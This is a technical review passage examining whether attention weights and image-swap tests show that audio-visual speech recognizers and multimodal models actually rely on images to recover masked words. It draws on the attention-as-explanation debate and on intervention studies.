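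The position of the numbers may also matter. Captions often begin with a number, as in "Two dogs run", when the decoder has no earlier words to use. The layer may give the image a high weight there whatever word comes next. Whatever the reason, the grounding rate can be high where the image adds almost nothing to recovery. The adverbs are a milder example, since a third of the recovered adverbs count as grounded although the audio-only model did slightly better on them.

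Except for number words, the word types rank in nearly the same order by grounding rate as by gain. The object-region model provides better evidence that the two are connected. Switching from the whole image to object regions raised the recovery rate by 16 points for colors and 8 for adjectives, and the grounding rate rose too, from 66.3% to 92.0% for colors and from 68.5% to 87.0% for adjectives. So the model gave the image more weight for colors once the visual input made them easier to recover, as expected if the weight tracks how useful the image is. The match is imperfect, because the grounding rate for verbs also rose, by 8.5 points, while their recovery rate stayed the same.

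### Missed words and intact words

The grounding rate leaves out every masked word that the model got wrong. In the random-masking study, the model with images missed 52% of the silenced nouns and about 70% of the adjectives, colors, verbs and adverbs. The researchers don't report how often the image had a high weight at these words.

If the visual weight also exceeded 0.5 for 93% of the nouns the model missed, a high weight would be its usual response to a masked noun, regardless of whether it found the right one. If the figure were 40%, a high weight would be associated with success, which would be much better evidence that the image helped. The published rates are compatible with both. A high weight does sometimes accompany a failure, as when the model wrote "child" for a silenced "toddler". The researchers took this as a sign that the model had found the right content in the image but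 put it in the wrong form, which is plausible for this example.

There is no grounding rate for intact words either. The plot of weights around the gap offers a limited comparison, because many of the neighboring words are intact, but the neighbors of a noun are mostly articles, adjectives and prepositions. The plot would look much the same if the model gave the image a high weight at every noun, including intact ones.

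A better test would compare the weight at the same word when silenced and when audible. The researchers had the data for this because they made four copies of every recording with different amounts of masking. If the weight at "dog" were 0.8 in the silenced copy and 0.2 in the clean one, the missing audio would be the obvious cause. If it were 0.8 in both, the model would be responding to the type of word.

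### Regions of the photograph

The whole-image model receives a single vector for the photograph, so its visual weight can't show which part of the picture mattered. The object-region model has another set of attention weights over the 36 rectangles that the object detector marks. Srinivasan and colleagues ranked the rectangles by weight for every correctly recovered word in the development recordings. On average, the top rectangle received about 40% of the weight and the top three together about 70%. An even spread would give them 2.8% and 8.3%.

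To check whether these were the right regions, the researchers used Flickr30K Entities, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the things each caption mentions. These boxes are far fewer than the detector regions. *Supervised Visual Attention for Simultaneous Multimodal Machine Translation* (2022), which trains a translation model on the same annotations, reports an average of 4.3 per image.

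The researchers measured the match between a detector region $R$ and a human-drawn box $B$ by *intersection over union*, the area that the two share divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(R, B) = \frac{\text{area}(R \cap B)}{\text{area}(R \cup B)}$$

A value of 1 means the rectangles coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. The researchers counted a match when the value exceeded 0.5, which requires two rectangles of equal size to share more than two-thirds of their area. In their illustration, the region the model attended to most when it recovered "bike" has a value of 0.72.

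For each recovered word, the researchers took the $K$ regions with the highest weights and the boxes for all phrases in the caption that contain the word. The word counted as a success if any of these regions matched any of these boxes. For "red" in "red shorts", the box is the one around the shorts, so the test checks whether the model attended to the shorts when it recovered "red". They left out words without a box, and all verbs and adverbs because too few had one. As a baseline, they repeated the test with $K$ regions picked at random.

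| Recovered words | Top region | One random region | Top three | Three random | Top five | Five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 44.7% | 5.9% | 71.7% | 17.4% | 83.6% | 27.2% |
| Places | 45.3% | 6.8% | 68.9% | 16.6% | 82.3% | 26.5% |
| Adjectives | 46.3% | 5.9% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 80.4% | 26.2% |
| Colors | 49.4% | 6.8% | 71.7% | 15.5% | 83.2% | 28.1% |

The top region matches the annotated object for 45 to 49% of the recovered words, about seven times as often as a random region. This is good evidence that the attention is not arbitrary. At least one of the top five regions matches for 80 to 84% of the words, but this is an easier test, since only one of the five has to match and the fifth may have had very little weight. The top region's match rate is better evidence of what the decoder received, because that region had 40% of the weight.

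A top region that fails the test might still contain enough information to produce "dog", for example if it covers only the dog's head, or the dog and much of the lawn. The researchers also don't say how often at least one of the 36 regions matched the box, so the highest possible score is unknown.

A random region is a weak baseline because many of these photographs show one prominent person or animal, which the caption usually mentions. A model that always attended to the most prominent object, whatever word was missing, would also beat a random choice by a wide margin. A stricter baseline would be the region that the model attends to for a different word in the same caption. The published examples suggest that the model would beat this baseline at least sometimes. For one caption, it attended to the dog when it recovered "dog" and to the ball when it recovered "ball".

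Caglayan and colleagues had noticed something similar in translation. Attention maps were more consistent in a model trained with hidden nouns than in one trained on intact captions. In one caption, "son" was misspelled as "song". The model trained on intact captions translated the misspelling. The model trained with hidden nouns, which received a placeholder instead of the word, attended to the right part of the image and wrote *enfant*, French for "child". This is a single example, with no count of how often it happened.

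### Right region, wrong word

The overlap test, like the grounding rate, covers only words that the model recovered correctly, but Srinivasan and colleagues also show one caption with errors. The model attended to the right regions for four silenced words in that caption. It recovered "dresses" and "walking" but confused pink with purple and "ship" with "sign". Pink and purple look alike, so the decoder may have received imprecise color information. The second error is harder to explain by appearance.

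Later work on general-purpose models that answer questions about images suggests that such failures are common. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked four models about text in photographs and compared the attention inside the correct box with the average for boxes of the same size. They first divided each model's attention by its attention when prompted for a general description of the image. This step, which the 2020 test lacks, reduces the influence of regions that attract attention whatever the question. The models attended to the correct box more than to others, and about as strongly when their answers were wrong as when they were right.

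Zhang and colleagues traced many of the errors to fine detail. One model, LLaVA-1.5, attended to the correct region but failed to identify the detail in it. When they added an enlarged crop of that region to the input, the model's accuracy on the questions with the smallest text rose from 39% to 70%.

Other errors have more to do with prior expectations. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that the deeper layers of several model families attend to the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong, and attributes these errors partly to text associations that override the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a model that attends to the legs of a three-legged animal but still miscounts them because what it has memorized about such animals influences its answer. The 2020 speech model could fail in a similar way if it attended to a purple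 dress but wrote the color that most often precedes "dress" in the captions.

In a more controlled experiment, *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) inserted a false statement about the image, such as the wrong color for a cap, at the start of a model's written reasoning. The model could answer the questions correctly on its own. On everyday scenes, ten models averaged 50% correct after the false statement, compared with 94% after a neutral sentence.

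Lyu and colleagues then measured the ratio of attention density on the object in question to that on the rest of the image in two of the models. For MiMo-VL-7B, the ratio was 3.9 when the model adopted the false claim and 3.8 when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratios were 1.5 and 3.1, so stronger attention to the object accompanied recovery in that model. When the researchers increased attention to the image in these two models, the share of correct answers changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

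These models have many layers through which visual information can travel, while the 2020 speech model has only one route from the image to the decoder, so their results don't carry over to it directly. But they make it more important to know how often the speech model's top region matched the annotated object for words it got wrong, a figure that is missing. If the region also matched for about 45% of those words, attending to the right region would not explain why the model got the others right.

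## Whether an attention weight measures reliance

Srinivasan and colleagues found high visual attention weights at silenced words and concluded that their models use the photographs to fill the gaps. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the weights reflect how much the photographs affect the output. The assumption can fail in several ways, some of which follow from the arithmetic of the attention layer.

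### Weights that must sum to 1

The hierarchical layer computes one score for the audio, $e_a$, and one for the image, $e_v$. The formula for the visual weight can be rewritten as

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(e_v - e_a))}$$

so the weight depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 4.2 for the image and 2.0 for the audio give a visual weight of 0.9, and so do scores of −0.8 and −3.0. The raw scores are no more informative than the weight, because adding the same number to both changes nothing in the model's output.

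The two attention weights must sum to 1, so the layer can't give both inputs a low weight. Suppose a word is silenced and the photograph doesn't help identify it. Ideally, the decoder would use neither input and predict the word from the language prior. But if the layer has learned to give silence a low weight, the rest of the weight goes to the image.

Training could teach the layer to shift weight to the image vector at a gap even if the image were useless. The audio summary there still contains information about the surrounding speech, because the encoder mixes it in and the decoder may attend to an audible neighbor of the missing word. The decoder could then output that neighbor twice. Shifting weight to the image vector would suppress the misleading audio, and any fixed vector would work equally well.

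Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, describe the same constraint in attention generally, where lowering one item's score moves its weight to the others. They multiply each weighted vector by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1 and don't rescale the result, so the total can shrink. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that marks which passages support each answer, the gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors. However, a ranking score for the supporting passages rose only from 0.911 to 0.914. In a speech model, gates like these could turn down both the audio and the image at a gap.

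The constraint can't fully explain the speech results. If the model were only shifting weight away from silence, the visual weight would rise equally at every gap, but it was higher for missing nouns than for missing adverbs.

### High weights on uninformative vectors

Suppose someone replaces the photograph, which changes the image vector from $v$ to $v'$, and the visual weight stays the same. The input to the upper decoder layer then changes by

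$$\Delta z_t^{\text{hier}} = \alpha_v (v' - v)$$

How much the attention output changes when one photograph is swapped for another depends on both the attention weight and the difference between their image vectors. If the image vector is nearly the same for every photograph, the change is close to zero however high the weight is.

In an invented example, two models choose only between "dog" and "horse". Both give "dog" a probability of 70% when the photograph shows a dog. In both, the log-odds of "dog" rise by 2 for each unit increase in the first entry of the decoder's input and fall by 2 for each unit increase in the second.

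| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual attention weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Image vector, photograph of a dog | (2.02, 0.99) | (2, 0) |
| Image vector, photograph of a horse | (2.00, 1.00) | (0, 2) |
| Change in decoder input, dog to horse | (−0.018, 0.009) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| Probability of "dog", photograph of a horse | 69% | 17% |

Model A gives the image three times as much attention weight as model B does, but replacing the image with a photograph of a horse barely changes model A's answer. If a word counted as grounded when the image's attention weight exceeded 0.5, every word that model A recovers would count and none of model B's would.

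The speech model's design allows vectors like model A's. The linear layer that produces the image vector trains along with the rest of the recognizer, and it can shrink the differences between photographs if they don't help. In the object-region model, the gain on colors makes a constant vector unlikely, since it would carry no information about color. Less extreme losses of detail remain possible, such as a vector that distinguishes beaches from streets but not dogs from horses.

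An input's contribution also depends on the length of its vector. Suppose the audio summary has a length of 4 and the image vector a length of 0.2. With a visual weight of 0.9, the image contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the audio contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, more than twice as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raised this problem for transformers and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

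That measure accounts for the image vector's size but not for how much it varies. In the example, the weighted image vector has a length of about 2.0 in model A and 0.6 in model B, so the measure ranks the models in the wrong order. Subtracting the average image vector first would fix the ranking, because the lengths would then be about 0.01 for model A and 0.42 for model B. Researchers could compute this for a trained speech model without retraining it.

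### The dispute over attention as explanation

By the time of the masked-speech studies, researchers working on text had been arguing for more than a year about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different output. They tested both predictions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, mostly with recurrent encoders that read the text in both directions.

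The first test compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. One was how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the other was how much it changes when the word is deleted. Agreement was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with the first measure and about 0.3 with the second. In most tasks the two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

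For the second test, they changed only the trained model's attention weights. Shuffling the weights often left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended to the word "waste", yet the median change after shuffling was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. One exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive. When the model had detected diabetes, changing the weights did change the output.

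Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted items instead of rearranging the weights. In classifiers with five or ten categories, they set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. It did not change in 86 to 91% of test cases. They also compared deleting the top item with deleting a random one. When only one of the two deletions changed the decision, it was usually the deletion of the top item.

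They then deleted items in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this with items ranked by how strongly the decision responded to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the second ranking needed fewer deletions than attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention needed fewer. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

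Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, they argued, so substituting weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. And reducing a review of some 179 words to a single positive-or-negative score leaves many weightings that give the same answer. They ran four tests of their own on yes-or-no text classification:

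- They trained models with equal weights on every word. On news articles, the score was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On some data it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights less remarkable.
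- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews it scored as well as the original, with an average difference in attention of 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. When they gave its weights to the simpler network, the score was only 0.700.

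So learned weights carry information about which words matter, but a model can make the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can offer a plausible account, but their own results are a reason not to treat it as the only faithful one. "Right for the right reasons" is a claim about faithfulness, so their reply is little help to the speech researchers.

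All three papers tested attention over the words of a text, and none tested a layer that divides its weight between two input channels. One difference favors the speech model: its image vector comes only from the photograph, so the visual weight applies to purely visual information. A recurrent text encoder mixes information from the whole text into every position, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this was why attention matched the other measures so poorly. With a simple encoder that doesn't mix words, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65, and Serrano and Smith found a similar improvement.

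The random-masking study has a rough counterpart to the test with equal weights. One of its designs, which joins the image vector to the audio summary without weighting, recovered at least 32.0% of the masked words, compared with 33.5% for the hierarchical model. The adjustable weights therefore added at most 1.5 points. The two designs differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the decoder can get most of the benefit of the image without varying a weight from word to word.

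In *Fine-Grained Grounding*, Srinivasan and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, for the point that attention is not always a perfect explanation. They say they examine it to see whether the weights match their intuition about how the model recovers words, and their data are sufficient for that modest aim. But they also say that the overlap between attended regions and annotated objects shows the model to be "verifiably leveraging the visual context", which is a claim about reliance and needs more evidence than attention weights.

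### Visual tokens in multimodal language models

The same problem has returned with language models that accept images. These models divide an image into patches and turn each into a vector, called a visual token, which they process alongside the words. There can be thousands of visual tokens, so engineers want to discard the unimportant ones. Many methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention.

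Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, prove that attention weights can't determine how much a visual token matters. They define a token's importance as the change in the log-probability of a fixed answer when the token's vector is set to zero and everything else stays the same. Their proof constructs two small networks, A and B, which receive the same input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and compute the log-probability of the answer as

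$$F_r = \log \sigma\Big(c + w_r^\top \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_j x_j\Big), \qquad r \in \{A, B\}$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $c$ is a constant. They set the parts of the network that compute the attention scores to zero, so every input has the same weight, $1/L$, in both networks. The networks differ only in the vector $w_r$, which reads the answer off the weighted average. Let $v$ be the visual token. In network A, they choose $w_A$ at right angles to $v$, so that $w_A^\top v = 0$. In network B, they choose $w_B = v / \lVert v \rVert^2$, so that $w_B^\top v = 1$.

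Setting $v$ to zero then changes nothing in network A but lowers the sum inside $\sigma$ by $1/L$ in network B. For example, with two inputs and $v = (0, 2)$, $w_A$ could be $(1, 0)$, and $w_B$ would be $(0, 0.5)$. Each input has an attention weight of 0.5 in both networks, but removing the image affects only network B.

The weight can also be misleading when the image vector is large and varies from picture to picture but has no effect, because the rest of the network doesn't respond to the direction in which it varies. The proof shows only that such networks exist. Training may seldom produce anything like network A, and Zheng and colleagues claim only that attention weights are not sufficient.

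In trained models, too, the attention an input receives can differ from its influence on the answer. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the visual contribution at one layer at a time in six models, scaled each edit to the same strength and measured how far the final answer probabilities moved. They used 48 questions to find the boundary, the layer after which the effect stayed low, and tested it on 72 others. On those 72, edits before the boundary had 14 to 26 times as much effect as edits after it.

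In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the boundary was at layer 12. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the model's attention for a question about a bowl, it was still attending near the bowl at layer 24. InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern on this question. The earlier layers have probably already copied what they need from the image into the vectors for the words, so attention in later layers adds little. Zhou and colleagues say that this single example doesn't indicate how common the pattern is. The boundary also applies only to the kind of edit they tested.

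Attention and intervention results agree better in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026), which studied eight models as they wrote long chains of reasoning. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens (words or parts of words) and then declined. It was strongest in the middle layers and weak in the last ones. Because attention may not measure causal contribution, Sammani and Deligiannis also removed all the visual tokens, either partway through the answer or from the last few layers. The table shows accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

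| Visual tokens removed | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | HallusionBench (illusions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 50.9% | 73.8% |
| After 50 generated tokens | 64.6% | 34.4% | 73.9% |
| After 100 | 69.9% | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| After 200 | 71.7% | 49.1% | 73.9% |
| From the last 5 layers | 73.1% | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| From the last 10 layers | 70.5% | 40.0% | 71.3% |
| From the last 15 layers | 52.1% | 26.1% | 68.9% |

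Removing the image early or from the middle layers generally did the most damage, as expected from the attention weights. Part of the recovery at later removal times is automatic, because removing the image at token 200 cannot affect an answer that has already ended.

The attention weights were a poorer guide than image removal to how much the model depended on the image. Attention changed similarly over time on all the benchmarks, but removing the image after 50 tokens lowered the score by 16.5 points on LogicVista and did not lower it on HallusionBench.

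*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied text-only models that had been told not to write a certain word. It found no relation between attention and compliance in the cases where most failures occurred. The share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model wrote the word and 0.012 when it complied. The paper describes attention as a signal of routing, which doesn't directly indicate whether the model uses the information.

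### Removing the visual weight at masked words

For masked speech, a similar intervention would test the inference directly without new training, but *Fine-Grained Grounding* doesn't include one. The trained hierarchical model would receive the correct photograph and a recording with silenced words. The first run would leave the model's attention weights unchanged. The second would set the visual weight to 0 and the audio weight to 1 at each masked word, and leave the weights at all other words alone. The test would count the masked words that the model gets right in the first run and wrong in the second. In both runs, the model should receive the correct preceding words, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

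This is Serrano and Smith's deletion test with only two items. They warned that the test is harder to interpret in tasks such as translation, where the model chooses from a large vocabulary and almost any disturbance might change the output. The same is true of speech. The model gave the image more than half the weight at most of the nouns it recovered, so a decoder input made up entirely of silent audio would be unfamiliar to it, and it would fail to recover some nouns for that reason alone.

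A second run can separate the two causes by keeping the visual weight as it was but replacing the image vector at the masked word with the average vector for all the training photographs. The decoder then receives a familiar kind of input with nothing specific to this photograph. If the model no longer recovers a word in this run, the original recovery depended on the photograph's content. In model A from the invented example, setting the weight to 0 could greatly reduce recovery, while using the average vector would change almost nothing.

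Both runs would miss some use of the image, because the upper decoder layer carries a memory from word to word. Visual information that entered at an audible word can therefore still influence a later gap. Repeating the test with the change at every word of the caption would show how much this matters.

The random-masking model recovered 479 of every 1,000 silenced nouns, a net gain of 107 over the audio-only model, and 444 of the 479 counted as grounded. If the attention weight measures reliance, replacing the photograph with the average vector should make the model lose most of the 444 and few of the other 35. If it loses only about 107, the image mattered for roughly as many nouns as the net gain, and the weight greatly overstates reliance. If it loses almost none, the high weights had nothing to do with what was in the photograph.

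Number words would be an especially useful case, because they had a high grounding rate but almost no gain in recovery. If the model still recovers the numbers after the replacement, it was guessing them despite the high attention weight. If it loses many, it was taking numbers from the photograph that it could also have guessed, and the comparison with the audio-only model underestimates how much it uses the photograph.

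## Changing or removing the image at test time

A simpler experiment changes the image without changing the trained model. In an *image swap*, which the papers call incongruent decoding, the model receives the correct audio or text with an image from a different example. If the output gets worse, it depended on having the right image. If the output stays the same, the model did not use whatever distinguishes one image from another.

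### The swap in translation

Elliott proposed the swap as a standard test for translation systems in 2018. Let $x_i$ be a sentence, $y_i$ its human translation, $v_i$ the correct image and $\bar v_i$ a wrong one. A system's *image awareness* is its average loss in quality when the image is wrong:

$$\text{awareness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[E(x_i, y_i, v_i) - E(x_i, y_i, \bar v_i)\big]$$

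$E$ can be any measure of quality. Elliott used METEOR and, separately, the probability that the system assigns to the human translation. The three systems were trained on 29,000 English captions with German translations. Elliott tested them on 1,014 others, shuffling the images five times.

| How the system uses the image | METEOR, correct images | METEOR, wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the vectors of the output words by it | 57.3 | 57.3 |
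| Sets the decoder's starting state with it | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Attends to its regions (hierarchical attention) | 55.0 | 53.3 |

In the current abstract, Elliott counts one of the three systems as sensitive to the swap. The count was two in an earlier version of the paper, because the second system's drop of 0.2 points was also statistically significant. One is the safer count because only the system with hierarchical attention was sensitive on both measures.

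That system also produced the worst translations of the three, even with the correct images, so sensitivity to the image doesn't guarantee good translations. In one of Elliott's examples, a man has Mardi Gras beads around his neck. With a wrong image, the system's translation left out the beads and said he was wearing a Hawaiian shirt. With the correct image, it still left out the beads.

Little in the data required the systems to use the images. The translators had written the German captions without seeing the images, and Elliott cites an earlier finding that only 13% of the German test captions needed correcting to match the image.

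### Intact and incomplete input

In 2019, Srinivasan and colleagues tried the swap on intact speech recordings, using their four models trained on undamaged audio. A random image raised the word error rate by only about 0.5 points. The models still did up to 3.5 points better than the audio-only model, so most of their advantage did not require the right photograph. However, the intact recordings contained every word, so the photograph was of little use.

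Caglayan and colleagues kept only the first few words of each English caption, replaced the rest with placeholders, and trained a separate French translation system for each number of words kept. They swapped the images by supplying them in reverse order. The table gives METEOR scores.

| Words left visible | Correct images | Wrong images | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
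| 6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

Wrong images lowered the score by 6.4 points with four words visible and by 0.7 with the full sentence. The system's design was the same throughout, so a small drop with complete text is weak evidence that a design can't use images, since the text may have been enough.

### The swap under random word masking

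The random-masking study tested its hierarchical model in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues silenced words in the test recordings and gave the model either the correct photograph or an unrelated one. These are the recovery rates, with the audio-only model for comparison:

| Chance of masking each word | Correct image | Wrong image | Audio-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.6% | 29.3% | 36.6% |
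| 40% | 36.0% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| 60% | 31.3% | 20.2% | 25.7% |

The paper's text gives the average drop as 7%, but its table shows drops of 11.3, 11.3 and 11.1 points, an average of about 11. In relative terms, the drops are between 28% and 35%. The 7% figure may come from comparing the wrong-image results with the audio-only model, where the average shortfall is 6.4 points.

A drop of 11 points is strong evidence that the model's output depends on the image. It is better evidence than the gain over the audio-only model, because it comes from testing one trained model with only the image changed. Regularization acts during training, so it can't explain the drop.

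But with a wrong photograph, the model still recovers 65 to 72% as many words as with the correct one. It probably gets most of these from the language prior. Some may be words it misses with the correct photograph, since a swap can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. Even so, a correct word often doesn't show that the model needed the correct photograph.

Srinivasan and colleagues report the results of the image swap by masking level but not by type of word. A breakdown by word type would help, and they already had test recordings with only nouns, only colors or only adverbs silenced. If the photograph supplies the names of visible things, a wrong one should cause many errors on nouns and few on adverbs. If it causes as many errors on adverbs as on nouns, an unrelated photograph probably disrupts the decoder in general.

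The effect was larger under entity masking. In *Looking Enhances Listening*, Srinivasan and colleagues found that a model given the wrong images recovered 43.5% fewer nouns and 52.7% fewer places than the audio-only model, in relative terms. It recovered about 26% of nouns and 20% of places, compared with 57.8% and 57.0% with the correct images. The photograph probably matters more here because every masked word refers to something visible.

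### Harm from a wrong image

With a wrong image, the hierarchical model does worse than a model that has no image at all. The drop therefore combines two effects:

$$\underbrace{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}_{\text{drop}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{audio}})}_{\text{benefit}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{wrong}})}_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $R$ is the recovery rate with the right image, with a wrong image, or for the audio-only model. At 20% masking, the benefit is 4.0 points and the harm is 7.3. At 60% masking, they are 5.6 and 5.5. The drop is nearly the same at both levels (11.3 and 11.1 points), although the image is more useful at 60%. Treating the drop at 20% masking as the benefit of the image would overestimate that benefit almost threefold.

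An invented example shows why the harm can be so large. Suppose the surrounding words alone give a silenced "dog" a probability of 60%. A photograph of a dog raises this to 90%, and a photograph of a horse lowers it to 10%. Adding the right photograph raises the probability by 30 points, but swapping it for the wrong one lowers the probability by 80. The better a model can guess a word from context, the less the right image can raise the word's probability and the more a wrong image can lower it. This would also explain why the harm shrinks with heavier masking, which leaves fewer words the model could have guessed.

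When Caglayan and colleagues hid the nouns for visible things, they also found that the wrong images lowered translation scores more than the correct images raised them. In their most sensitive system, swapping the images lowered METEOR by 9.7 points in French, 6.5 in German and 4.1 in Czech, more than twice the gain from the correct images in each language.

Conversely, an image can help even when swapping it does almost nothing. In *MLLM-based Speech Recognition*, Guan, Trinh and colleagues (2025) had a synthetic voice read two of three equations shown in a picture and covered the second half of each spoken equation with noise. Adding the picture to the audio lowered the average word error rate from 10.3% to 10.0%. They then trained a model on the audio, the picture, lip movements and text extracted from the picture by character-recognition software. Swapping the picture given to this model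 made almost no difference at most noise levels.

Guan and colleagues suggest that the picture may have helped mainly through regularization. That is possible, but the four-input model still had the text extracted from the correct picture, so it could get most of the picture's useful content even after the swap. Swapping pictures in the model that receives only audio and the picture would be a fairer test. In general, a swap underestimates how useful an input's content is when another input carries the same content.

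Testing with a wrong image also underestimates dependence when that image happens to show the masked object. The photographs in the spoken-caption corpus show people and animals, so the swap often replaces one picture of a dog with another. If this happened a quarter of the time, a drop of 15 points with pictures that never show the masked object would appear as a drop of about 11. Srinivasan and colleagues mention overlap between images as a likely reason why models trained on wrong images still gained slightly.

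### Three dogs

A random swap changes everything in the picture at once. In *Fine-Grained Grounding*, Srinivasan and colleagues ran a more targeted experiment on number words. Their object-region model had given the image a lot of attention for these words but gained almost nothing from it. They took the 49 test captions that contain "three dogs", silenced "three" and tested the model with different photographs.

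| Photograph | "Three" recovered |
|---|---|
| The original for each caption | 24.5% (12 of 49) |
| One photograph of three clearly separate dogs | 93.9% (46 of 49) |
| One photograph of three dogs that are hard to tell apart | 2.0% (1 of 49) |

The recordings are the same in all three rows, so the difference must come from the photographs. The clear photograph also overcame the language prior, which strongly favors "two". This helps explain the odd result for number words. The image can evidently determine which number the model writes, but that number is often wrong, so the image's strong influence produces little gain.

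The data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that the model can count objects when they are easy to distinguish. Each of the two new conditions uses a single photograph, so the 49 captions show that the photograph's effect is consistent across sentences, but not that other clear photographs would have the same effect. Something else about the clear photograph, such as the background or the arrangement of the dogs, could have led the model to write "three". The researchers say that both pictures came from the dataset, but they don't say which part. If the clear one was among the training photographs, the model may have learned to associate it with "three dogs".

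The experiment also doesn't compare three with other numbers, so a model that writes "three" whenever it detects several separate animals would score the same as one that counts. A stronger experiment would use many clear photographs each of two, three and four dogs and check whether the number in the transcript changes with the number in the picture.

The results with the original photographs suggest that clutter is only part of the problem. The researchers judged about 55% of these photographs to be cluttered. If the model did as well on every clear original as on the chosen clear photograph, and as badly on every cluttered one as on the chosen cluttered photograph, it would recover

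$$0.45 \times 93.9\% + 0.55 \times 2.0\% \approx 43\%$$

The actual figure was 24.5%. The chosen clear photograph was probably easier than most, or the model used something other than the number of dogs.

### Removing the image

Removing the image avoids misleading the model with wrong content. But a model that has always received a photograph needs some input in its place, and a blank rectangle is unlike the photographs it usually receives. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing the image in seven models that answer questions about images. One of the tests was POPE, which asks whether a certain object is in the picture and on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

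| Image given to the model | Accuracy on POPE, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 94–98% |
| Photograph with 75% of its area blacked out | 76–81% |
| Photograph blended with 75% random noise | 54–75% |
| None | 50–57% |

Without an image, the models were close to guessing, so they do depend on the image overall, but they still did fairly well with only a quarter of it visible. The damage is nominally 75% in both middle rows, but Gemma-3-12B scored 80% with the black areas and 54% with the noise, so a result from one kind of damage is a poor guide to the effect of another.

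Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as an answer. When heavy noise made the image unreadable, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%, but neither ever chose it when there was no image.

In translation, removing the image often changes little. *ImgMT* (2026) tested four recent models on text from infographics, giving them the full image, an image of the text alone, or no image. No model did best with the full image, and for three of them, the best and worst conditions differed by at most 0.49 points on chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. The text was usually unambiguous, so the models had little need for the image. *Memory Reviving, Continuing Learning and Beyond* (2025) also found that adding images seldom improved translations. But removing them noticeably hurt models such as Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2 on CoMMuTE, a test made up of ambiguous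 sentences.

### High scores without an image

The score without an image matters because it can be surprisingly high. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images that were not supplied, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. A detailed and confident description is therefore poor evidence that a model has used an image, or even received one.

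They then ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks, and the medical ones were near the top of that range.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% from the questions alone, which is 71% of its full score. Random guessing would give 20%. Counting only the accuracy above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%.

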